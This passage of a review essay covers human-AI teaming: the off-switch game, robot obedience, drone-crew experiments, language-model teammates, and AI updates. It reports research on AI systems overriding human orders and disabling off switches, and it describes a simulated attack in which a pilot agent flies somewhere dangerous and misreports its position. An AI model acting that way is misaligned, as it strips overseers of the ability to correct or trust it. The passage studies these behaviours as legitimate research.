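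In novel conditions, the useful clue may well mean nothing until someone combines it with what the other party knows. In the earlier database example, the agent sees a table that no code uses, and the developer knows that a colleague keeps records somewhere. Neither fact is alarming on its own, so if they only compare how safe they think the deletion is, they may quickly agree that it's fine.

### When a machine should leave the decision to a person

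So far the AI has submitted to the person's decision, but a capable agent might be able to act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine designed to benefit a person would have reason to let that person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The person knows how good the action is for them, but the machine is unsure.

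Suppose the agent estimates that a database command has an 80% chance of saving ten hours of work and a 20% chance of losing 30. Acting at once saves 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 hours on average, and switching off saves none. If the agent first asks a developer who always decides correctly, the command runs only if it would save time. Asking therefore saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours on average, so the value of deferring to the developer is six hours more than acting at once.

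If the developer makes the right decision only 90% of the time, regardless of the kind of command, asking is still worth 6.6 hours. If the developer decides by coin toss, asking is worth only one hour, and the agent would do better to act at once. Asking is better than acting at once only if the developer is right more than about 57% of the time.

Whether asking helps also depends on how uncertain the agent is. If it is 98% sure that the command is good, acting at once is worth 9.2 hours, while asking the developer who is right 90% of the time is worth less than 8.8. The developer would have to be right more than 94% of the time for asking to be better. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and asking lowers the expected value if the person might make a mistake.

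Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case in which the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of asking over the better of the other two options. E[π′] measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its real value, so it roughly measures good judgement. Pr(C) is the chance that the person reverses the machine's best guess. More uncertainty and better judgement both favour asking. A strong expectation in either direction counts against asking, because a reversal is then more likely to be a mistake.

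One example from the literature of a person who shouldn't have the last word is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The goal is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from. Too little uncertainty is more dangerous than too much. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a person who communicates preferences imperfectly, and finds that when the person is not fully rational, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

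In these models, the person knows what the action is worth. The developer who gets a single approval request at six in the morning doesn't know that, and may be right closer to 50% of the time than 90%. Making the agent's work easier to understand would therefore help the developer and give a well-designed agent a better reason to ask for approval.

### Orders from people who make mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who gives a robot a long series of orders, some of them poor. They compared an obedient robot, which follows every order, with an inferring robot, which treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its current estimate. They proved that the best possible robot is completely obedient only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, the best inferring robot eventually does better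 than an obedient one.

The advantage is largest with the least reliable people, but it takes longer to appear with them because poor orders are also poor evidence. As the estimate improves, the robot eventually follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway, so the person has final authority in name only.

These results depend on the robot having an accurate model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's list of relevant features was wrong. A robot with irrelevant extra features still did better than an obedient one, and it followed more orders than it would have with the correct list. A robot with missing features followed fewer orders than it should have, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Similarly, an agent that doesn't account for other people's use of a database may overrule the developer because the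 order makes no sense without that consideration.

Another proposal is for the robot to check whether its list of features is complete. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders at the start, ten in the simulation, and tests whether the estimate it would form from each order alone would lead it to choose that same order. If it often wouldn't, the list is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this check reduced the damage from missing features and did not worsen results when the list was complete.

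This is a reason to be cautious about the 98% in the off-switch example. The agent calculated that figure from its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong in novel conditions, and the figure doesn't account for that possibility. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. That seems right, at least when the person can tell what they are ordering. Another of their examples, a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving, is a good reason not to make the rule absolute.

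### What synergy leaves out

Ferrario and colleagues, who set out the condition for synergy given above, think researchers expect too much of it. They object that synergy has little theory behind it, so a finding that a pair achieved it doesn't explain how the two combined what they knew. They add that synergy can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so it can't help a patient decide whether to accept today's diagnosis.

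They also object that synergy is purely relative. If a person is right in 30 cases out of 100 and an AI is right in 35, they achieve synergy by getting 40 right together, even though nobody should want advice that is wrong in the other 60. A good overall result may also hide worse errors for one group of patients. Finally, the yes-or-no test ignores how large the improvement is and how much time and effort it takes.

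The objection about timing applies to every measure of accuracy, so it is a weak reason to single out synergy. The other two practical objections, that synergy is relative and that it ignores cost, are stronger because a human-AI pair can achieve synergy and still be a bad way to make decisions.

One proposal is to treat synergy as one piece of evidence that a human-AI pair is reliable. It draws on computational reliabilism, a theory that someone is justified in accepting a result if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. Here the process is the person and the AI working together under a set procedure. Evidence for its reliability includes a history of synergy, sound validation, a sensible treatment of uncertainty, and the institution's training, monitoring and clear responsibility for mistakes.

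On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Nobody can outperform a perfect AI, but a person who defers to one may still be part of a reliable process. In another example, a forensic examiner compares voices using a speaker-recognition tool. The examiner and the tool usually agree, and gaining a little more accuracy would delay hearings. The laboratory can be dependable without trying to maximise synergy. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

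They handle cost by calculating a net gain:

net gain = Δ − λc

Here Δ is the number of errors the pair saves compared with the better party alone, which differs from the Δ in the off-switch game. The cost of working together is c, and λ is the improvement an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose the AI is better than Omar alone, his overrides save three errors per 100 cases, and he spends two minutes on each case. A hospital that wants at least one fewer error per hour of review would need 3.3 fewer errors for his 200 minutes, so the net gain is about −0.3. At one minute per case, it would be about +1.3.

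The repair provides better questions but no way to weigh the answers. Two hospitals could look at the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether a pair is reliable enough. The net gain also doesn't reflect the danger in Omar's case. As long as the AI remains the better party, he prevents a net three errors both before and after conditions change, even though the pair's total errors rise from 17 to 37.

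The reporting checklist that Ferrario and colleagues add to their proposal is more useful here. Its users report the losses of the person, the AI and the pair separately, and specify in advance which events will trigger a new evaluation. A hospital that followed it would notice the AI's errors doubling from 20 to 40, provided somebody checked the new cases against the right answers.

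## Experiments on information exchange in mixed drone crews

The doctor and the model that pooled their evidence by trading estimates had a big advantage because they followed a protocol that set their turns. In most joint work nobody assigns turns, and people have to notice for themselves when a partner needs information they have. Researchers at Arizona State University have studied how crews do this while flying a simulated drone, sometimes with a machine as the third member.

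### Three roles and one photograph

The crew photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point along it. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer adjusts the camera and compares each picture with a folder of good examples. They communicate only by text chat. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 to 13 targets, though the hardest has 20.

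No crew member can get a good photograph alone, because the pilot doesn't know where to go or what height the camera needs, and the navigator and photographer cannot steer. Each target therefore takes three exchanges in a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the target (information), the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed (negotiation), and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good (feedback).

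Suppose the drone is at 2,000 feet and the photographer needs it at 3,000. If the photographer says so early, before anyone asks, they are pushing information, and the pilot can climb on the way to the target. Otherwise the pilot has to pull the information by asking for it, perhaps when the drone is already over the target. Pulling also requires the pilot to know there is something to ask about, which is where common ground tends to fail.

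Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe how the laboratory scores all this. A crew starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses some for missed targets, slow work and time spent with alarms on. Observers count pushes and pulls, such as status updates and questions about a teammate's status. The researchers also introduce "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission, and record whether the crew overcomes them. A further score, κ, captures the timing of the three exchanges:

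κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I, N and F are the times of information, negotiation and feedback. If these are minutes 2, 5 and 6, κ is 4. If the navigator's information arrives after the negotiation, κ is below 1.

### Measuring how repetitive a crew is

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), a summary of three of the laboratory's experiments, uses another measure, determinism. The researchers note who sent a message in each minute of the mission and compare every minute with every other. Two minutes match if the same people sent messages in both. Determinism is the share of these matches that belong to a longer repeated sequence.

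In this invented example, one person writes in each of six minutes, and a sequence needs at least two minutes to count.

| Crew | Who writes in minutes 1 to 6 | Matching minutes | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Navigator, pilot, photographer, navigator, pilot, photographer | 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | 100% |
| B | Navigator, pilot, photographer, photographer, navigator, pilot | 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 4 | 67% |
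| C | Navigator, pilot, photographer, pilot, navigator, photographer | 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 6 | 0% |

Each member of each crew writes twice. Crew A repeats its whole sequence. Crew B repeats only "navigator, then pilot", so two of its three matches count toward determinism. Crew C never repeats a sequence. The researchers call crews with high determinism rigid, those with low determinism unstable, and those in between metastable.

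The measure does not include the content of the messages. It also counts silence as a pattern, so a crew in which nobody writes for five minutes looks highly organised.

### A human pilot with a machine's label

In the first experiment, 20 crews flew five missions each. Every pilot was human, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in half the crews that their pilot was synthetic. This separates the effect of believing a teammate is a machine from the effect of working with one.

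Cooke and colleagues report that average mission scores were nearly the same for people who believed their pilot was human (259) and people who believed it was synthetic (256). Those who thought the pilot was synthetic liked it more and reported a lower workload by the end. They also sent more suggestions (696 versus 511), though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

A later, less favourable analysis, *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2018), found that crews who believed the pilot was synthetic planned less and performed worse. The 2019 summary adds that these crews were less efficient at the targets and communicated more repetitively. In its example of one crew from each group, determinism was 77.6% in the crew with the supposedly synthetic pilot and 46% in the other.

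The case for an effect of belief alone is fairly weak. The 2016 report found no reliable difference in determinism between the groups (p = 0.23). When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had ever suspected that the synthetic pilot was human, 90% said yes. The question was leading, so many may have suspected it only when they read the question, but it is unclear how many believed the story during the missions. The 2016 report also says the comparison crews had not met their remote pilot, while the 2019 summary says all three members met when they signed their consent forms. If they did meet, the groups differed in more than what they were told about the pilot.

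### A cognitive model in the pilot's seat

The second experiment used an actual AI pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a software framework that imitates human memory and skill. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Ten crews flew with it, ten with an untrained person as pilot, and ten with an experimenter who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right time.

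| Pilot | Mission score | Efficiency at targets | Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | Status updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive model | 293 | 820 | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Untrained person | 249 | 866 | 2.3 | 19.3 |
| Trained experimenter | 398 | 939 | 3.2 | 25.5 |

The difference in mission score between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but crews with the model reliably handled targets less efficiently. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that such an agent has potential as a full teammate but needs to improve at the team level.

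The experimenter's crews did best on all these measures. Their odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of crews with an untrained pilot and seven times those of crews with the model. The experimenter was also better at flying, which accounts for some of the advantage in the scores. Still, the navigators and photographers were newcomers in all three groups, and one teammate with good timing seems to have helped them a great deal.

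### Failures and an attack

In the third experiment, an experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot and its limited vocabulary. Twenty crews flew ten missions over two sessions, a week or two apart. From the second mission on, they had to deal with failures. In an automation failure, a display lost information, such as the distance to the next point. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed. Near the end of the last mission, the crews faced a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew to a site the crew knew to be dangerous and claimed to be somewhere else.

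With practice, the crews pushed more information, pulled less and scored better. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the automation failures, in which a screen broke, but fewer of the autonomy failures, in which a partner malfunctioned. The later autonomy failures may simply have been harder. The crews also handled the attack poorly.

The 2019 summary compares one successful crew with one unsuccessful crew in the final mission. The successful crew wrote more during all three kinds of failure and overcame them all, including the attack. The other crew wrote more only when the display failed. Its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and its photographer may not have noticed the attack.

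Nobody in these experiments had to approve the pilot's actions, so the results are evidence about teamwork and only indirectly about final authority. The attack comes closest to a test of supervision. A navigator with a veto would have had to notice that the pilot's messages didn't match the aircraft's position before using it.

### How a quiet pilot might make a crew rigid

The researchers attribute their results to a chain of effects that began with the synthetic pilot. It could ask for what it needed to reach the next target, but it had very little data on what the other crew members needed, so it seldom volunteered information.

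The human teammates changed how they communicated. In crews with an untrained human pilot, questions about each other's status fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last, presumably because people had learned to supply the answers unasked. Crews with the model asked 5.5 such questions throughout and sent the fewest status updates. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's.

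The resulting crew was rigid. Its messages followed the same pattern, with long silences, and nobody was used to speaking first when something unexpected happened. Communication in crews with untrained human pilots was too irregular to rely on. The experimenter's crews were in between and coped best with surprises, so the researchers conclude that a team needs moderate flexibility.

The evidence for entrainment is better than the evidence for moderate flexibility, but it has gaps. Cooke and colleagues say that crews with the model requested information more than they volunteered it. But those crews asked fewer questions than the others from the first mission on, so it would be more accurate to say that they communicated less overall. If the totals include the pilot's own messages, part of the difference is due to the pilot sending fewer of them.

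The argument for moderate flexibility rests largely on three groups, one of which had an expert pilot. Good timing could have improved both the flying and the pattern of messages, even if the pattern did not itself improve the flying. The supposedly rigid crews also did about as well at roadblocks as the supposedly unstable ones. No level of determinism is clearly the right one. In the second experiment, the example crews had 52% determinism with the model, 47% with the experimenter and 34% with an untrained pilot. But in the first experiment, a crew with 46% was the example of loose communication. In the third, the successful crew had 48% and the unsuccessful one 54%, a small gap between two hand-picked crews.

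Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, analysed the second experiment with a different measure, based on how much each crew reorganised its messages, its use of the controls and the movement of the aircraft when conditions changed. As with the first measure, crews with the model adjusted least and looked rigid. But the experimenter's crews reorganised more across all three, which suggests that they were very flexible rather than moderately so. Crews with an untrained pilot had seemed too changeable by the first measure, but now seemed to vary their communication too little.

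### Pushing information and trusting a teammate

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) later examined whether people volunteer more information to teammates they trust. In each of its 30 crews, an experimenter again played an AI pilot and, by design, never volunteered information. The first of five missions was routine, and the other four included failures. The navigator and photographer rated their trust in each teammate after the first mission and after the last.

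During the missions with failures, the two humans pushed more information to each other and to the AI pilot, although the photographer's increase towards the pilot narrowly missed statistical significance. The navigator sent the pilot more information than anyone else sent to any teammate. Overall, trust between the humans rose while trust in the AI fell. However, one reported result, that the navigator trusted the photographer less after the failures, contradicts the rise in trust between the humans.

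Sending a teammate more information is therefore a poor sign of trust. The navigator may have helped the pilot more because the pilot had become unreliable, and Bhatti and colleagues accept that some of the extra information may have been sent to compensate. Practice may also have contributed, since the routine mission always came first and crews in the earlier experiments also volunteered more information as they gained experience.

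### How much depends on the old pilot

Most participants were students at a university in Arizona who earned $10 an hour and had a few hours to learn the task. Experienced military crews might resist a quiet pilot's influence or notice sooner that something was wrong. With ten crews in each group, the experiments could miss moderate effects or exaggerate the ones they found.

In the first and third experiments and in the study of trust, people played the artificial pilot, which let the researchers stage the same failures for every crew. In the later studies, the pilot was quiet because the researchers scripted it that way, so those studies can show how people respond to a quiet partner but not whether AI systems will be quiet.

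The one real agent could misread ambiguous wording or malfunction, so participants used a template for their messages. In four missions it stopped responding even to well-formed messages, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. The template may have caused some of the rigidity, since people who have to phrase everything in an approved way probably say less. A modern language model would remove that restriction, so it matters whether the pattern holds without the template.

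### Language models in divided roles

Current language models are much better at asking for information than the synthetic pilot was at offering it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put 18 models into small teams and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. In one set of tests, a teammate held the decisive fact without realising it mattered, so the model had to ask for it. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while models with freely available weights passed 30%.

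The flagship models did less well, at 73%, when they had to act on a need nobody had mentioned, and the other models managed 16%. In one task, a supplier announces a price rise for Monday, and a colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In a hospital task, Opus found an allergic patient in the wrong place on a colleague's surgery list, while Astra never opened the list.

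This resembles the behavior of the synthetic pilot, which handled its own needs but missed everyone else's. In a closer study of six models, the models had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures, and they acted in 73 of the 76 runs where they did notice it. Three of those models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72% on a busy one. The tests had no human teammates, however, so they don't show whether people would adapt to a model that keeps missing needs.

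Time pressure makes the exchange harder. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. The clock runs while a model composes its answer. No pair of models from the five families tested defused a bomb in real time, whereas nine out of ten human pairs could. The models lost track of the situation, failed to spot ambiguous descriptions and rarely recovered from mistakes. Many still struggled when given a single puzzle and unlimited time to think, so slowness was only part of the problem.

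Rigidity is less clearly a problem for language models. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares groups of people with groups of models in a game where members adjust their choices using feedback on the whole group. The models changed their choices too readily, and training them to keep the same choice more often was one way to narrow the gap. The players had no distinct roles, so the game does not directly test the drone result, but the finding gives reason to doubt that artificial teammates are inherently rigid.

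In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of different models coordinated worse than teams of identical ones. Rotating the roles raised one mixed team's coordination score from 5.0 to 8.6, but identical teams averaged 11.9. *CollabSim* (2026) describes a ten-agent trading game in which one agent stopped trading near the deadline and made everything it needed itself. The group gradually broke up into separate producers. Interdependence can also fail in this way, with agents working alone when they could have helped each other.

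When people are involved, better information exchange doesn't reliably improve the result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model led discussions among people who each knew different facts. These groups shared about three more facts than groups without a facilitator, but did not make better decisions. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that people felt they collaborated better with an agent that shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, but they performed no better.

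Reading messages also takes attention. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), a language model's guidance helped people rescue more simulated victims per step but not more in total. They looked more at the chat and less at the scene. Experts kept checking the surroundings, while novices relied more on the guidance. A drone pilot who sends many messages could similarly distract a photographer who should be watching the camera, so volunteering information helps only when the other person needs it.

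The closest modern counterpart to the drone crews is software work with strictly separate roles. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used access controls so that a planner could read the full requirements, an executor could change the code, and a verifier gave the final verdict, but nobody could do all three. In teams made up only of models, the planner's messages contained 79% of the crucial terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The count may miss information that the executor used in other words. Even so, the planner had pushed most of what the executor needed and much of it seems to have gone unused, whereas the problem with the synthetic pilot was its silence.

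Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with people under the same rules. People in all-human teams put more effort into finding out what the other roles knew, while those who worked with AI agents often just approved the work quickly. The sample is small and the task is very different from flying a drone, but here too people exchanged less information with machine partners, even though these could hold a conversation.

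## Experiments on mutual adaptation between people and AI partners

The navigators and photographers who flew with a quiet synthetic pilot adapted to it by becoming quieter themselves. In mutual adaptation, the machine also changes its behaviour in response to the person. Much of the experimental evidence on how to build such a machine comes from the cooking game *Overcooked*.

In the version researchers use, two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Both get the same reward for each soup. One kitchen is a narrow ring, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction. In another, they can carry onions the long way round or pass them across a counter, and passing is faster but less obvious.

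### Why practice with copies fails

A common way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent plays many games with copies of itself and learns to repeat what scored well. Agents trained this way have beaten human experts at competitive games such as Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why self-play can fail when the agent has to cooperate with a person. In their competitive example, the agent picks the option that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person blunders. In their cooperative example, it tries for the 8 points available if both players choose well, but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the person chooses badly.

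Two partners can also fail without either making a mistake if they have learned different conventions, which are arbitrary rules that work only when both partners follow them. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a red and a blue player score only by standing on different green squares. In self-play, where an agent trains with a copy of itself, one pair might settle on red going up and blue going down, while a separately trained pair settles on the reverse. Both pairs do very well, but if red from the first pair plays with blue from the second, both go up and neither scores. Once a pair has found a convention that works, self-play gives neither player a reason to try another.

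Carroll and colleagues tested three types of agent as partners for people: one trained by self-play, one trained within a population of other agents, and one trained with an imitation of human players. They built the imitation from part of a set of recorded games between people, about 16 in each of five kitchens. Sixty people, recruited online, each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

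In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents that had trained only with other agents usually acted as if traffic would go only one way, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. These observations are informal but consistent with the scores.

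The differences were smaller with people than with a simulated player built from the rest of the recorded games. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real players worked out the agents' habits and adjusted, which the simulated player could not do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also compares recorded games and shows that such imitations miss part of what people do. Simulated players are therefore only a rough guide, and the rest of the evidence here comes mainly from real players.

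### Practising with clumsy partners

Collecting human games is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that doesn't need them. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and finished. They then trained a new agent with all of these versions as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

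The unfinished versions were essential. The table shows the average number of soups per simulated game with and without them in training.

| Partner in the test | Practised with finished agents only | Practised with all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Agents of varied skill | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. They delivered more soups with the new agent than with any of three rivals (p < 0.001 for each). One rival had practised with an imitation of people, and participants preferred the new agent to it only narrowly (p = 0.047), though they preferred the new agent overall. Participants earned ten cents per soup, so their average bonus of $6.74 equals about 3.4 soups per game across all partners.

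The new agent's behaviour explains some of this. It used two pots almost equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. In most kitchens it also spent more time moving, probably because it was stuck behind its partner less often.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared agents with an expert human partner in the ring kitchen. People who played with the expert scored 3.25 on average. Only one agent did better, and it had been deliberately exposed to different conventions in training. The result was borderline (p = 0.045) and came from a single kitchen. The more informative finding is that when the choice of convention mattered, the one found by self-play suited people only about half the time.

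### New partners in new kitchens

All of these agents had practised in the kitchens where they were later paired with people. When Jha and colleagues put agents trained in a single kitchen, including ones trained by Fictitious Co-Play, into 100 new kitchens of the same general kind, the agents delivered nothing. They had apparently learned sequences such as moving to the third square from the left, which are useless when the pot is in a different place.

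Jha and colleagues trained their own agent by self-play, but in constantly changing kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts, so that a habit that depends on one layout no longer helps. Eighty people then played with this agent and several others in one of two difficult kitchens. The new agent had never seen either kitchen, yet it outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agent that had practised there (p < 0.001).

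The new agent scored lower than E3T, a method that adds randomness to one partner during training and teaches its agent to predict what others will do. E3T had also trained in the test kitchens. But people rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and it collided with its human partners least often.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of agents across many kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in their training. A new agent then practised with these saved versions, also across many kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, and to do that well it had to anticipate its partner's next move.

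In this study, 73 people played with six kinds of agent, in random order, in the same two difficult kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it the most adaptable. This is probably the best recent result with human partners. However, the study did not include E3T, which had outscored one of the six, Jha and colleagues' agent, so it remains unclear which method gets the most soups delivered.

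*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested another training method with 40 people. Teams of one person and one agent still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the players' experience of the game.

These partners were all networks trained for this kind of game, not language models, and they couldn't discuss who would fetch the onions. A language model could, although the ones in the bomb-defusing game lost track of events once the timer started. A good result in *Overcooked* shows that a machine can adapt to a stranger's movements, which is a much narrower skill than dividing up a week's work.

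### When to lead and when to yield

Roboticists have proposed machines that estimate how willing a person is to adapt, then lead those who will probably follow and yield to the rest. This is a compromise between always yielding, which means following the person into a bad plan, and never yielding, which causes collisions.

In an invented example, an agent in the ring calculates that going clockwise would earn the pair three more soups than going anticlockwise, but the person sets off anticlockwise. If the agent goes clockwise anyway, either the person switches or the two block each other for a while, which loses them one soup. The agent assumes that half of all people are flexible and switch 80% of the time, while the other half are inflexible and switch 10% of the time.

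1. The chance that this person will switch is 45%. Holding its ground is worth 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.8 soups on average, compared with yielding at once, so the agent holds.
2. The person doesn't switch. Flexible people refuse 20% of the time and the others 90%, so the chance that this person is flexible falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.
3. The chance of a switch is now only 23%. Holding again would be worth 0.23 × 3 − 0.77 × 1, which is about −0.1 soups, so the agent yields.

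In general, the agent should persist with its own choice if p × G > (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance that the person switches, G is the gain if they do, and C is the loss from a stand-off. With these figures, the threshold for p is 25%. If the person had switched at the first attempt, the estimated chance that they were flexible would have risen to 89%, and the agent would have had more reason to lead the next time.

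The agent may get the person to change direction by persisting, and if the person refuses, the agent changes what it does next. A person can overrule the agent by carrying on, provided they can tell that it is testing them and isn't just stuck.

Zhang and colleagues found that their agent does something similar with its partner's skill. They could predict from the agent's internal activity, better than chance, whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and their predictions became more accurate as the game went on. In one situation in the ring, the agent dropped its onion into the nearest pot when its partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it preferred to take the onion to another pot so that at least one soup would get made.

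For human players, the same readings only loosely matched their self-reported experience. The example from the ring was hand-picked and involved two artificial players. It shows that an agent can learn to treat partners differently, but not that people do better when it does. Skill is also a poor measure of willingness to change, since an expert may have fixed habits and a beginner may follow anyone.

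### What people learn about their partner

People also adapt, often quickly. In the smallest kitchen that Carroll and colleagues used, two of the agents kept to one route to the serving point even when a person was in the way, so players learned to stand somewhere else. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study described letting the partner pick a job, such as filling the pot, and then taking the other job. Another complained that some partners were too chaotic to adapt to.

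Zhang and colleagues found that their agent predicted high scorers' movements more accurately than low scorers'. Good players may move more regularly, or being predictable may help the pair. The finding doesn't separate skill at the game from skill at working with an AI. To do that, researchers would have to score the same people alone and with a partner, and see who gained more than expected from their solo scores.

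In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so nobody could be good at spotting defects, but workers could learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance that it always failed on blue squares. They learned these error patterns more easily when the patterns involved few features and had no random exceptions.

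For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or pay to have the object checked perfectly. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and checking earned nothing after its cost. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every answer would break even on average and could expect to make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

### How a better AI can make a worse team

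When workers were halfway through the 150 objects, Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin for some of them, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. One group got a compatible update, which removed errors without adding new ones. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made some errors on kinds of objects it had previously got right.

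Workers with the compatible update did better than workers whose Marvin stayed the same. Those with the incompatible update had a Marvin that was more accurate than the original, but they did worse because they had to relearn which answers to trust.

An invented worst case, more extreme than the experiment, shows how much a worker could lose under these payments after an update. Suppose a fifth of the objects are blue squares, and Marvin gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A worker who has learned this checks the blue squares and accepts the rest, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 objects. After the update, Marvin gets every blue square right but fails on 15 of the other 80 objects. A worker who keeps to the old rule now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

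The researchers measure compatibility with a simple score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

An update that adds no errors has a C of 1. In the worst case above, the old Marvin was right about 80 objects and the new one is still right about 65 of them, so C is 65/80, or 0.81.

Real prediction models often had a lower C. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved all of them, but C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Few real updates use 25 times as much data, so most would probably be less disruptive.

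Developers can reduce the problem by changing the quantity that a model minimises in training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

The penalty applies only to cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. In the tests, a moderate penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Increasing compatibility further made the loss more obvious.

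An update can be dangerous even when the AI's overall accuracy is high. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Her supplier then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

In an invented example, she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. She assesses the younger patients herself and makes eight mistakes, so the pair makes eight errors. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients. She accepts its predictions for elderly patients without checking, so the pair now makes 28 errors. The compatibility score looks excellent overall, at 930/950, or 0.98, but among elderly patients it is 180/200, or 0.90.

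Bansal and colleagues allow for this with a stricter definition, which counts an update as compatible with a particular user if it adds no errors in the cases where that user trusts the AI. But a supplier with thousands of customers can hardly know when each of them trusts it. Telling users in which kinds of cases the AI's behavior has changed would be more practical, and the researchers suggest such explanations for updates that are only partly compatible.

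The doctor has final authority throughout. After the update, her authority protects her patients less because she is checking the wrong ones, and nothing on her screen shows this.

### Adapting to the wrong thing

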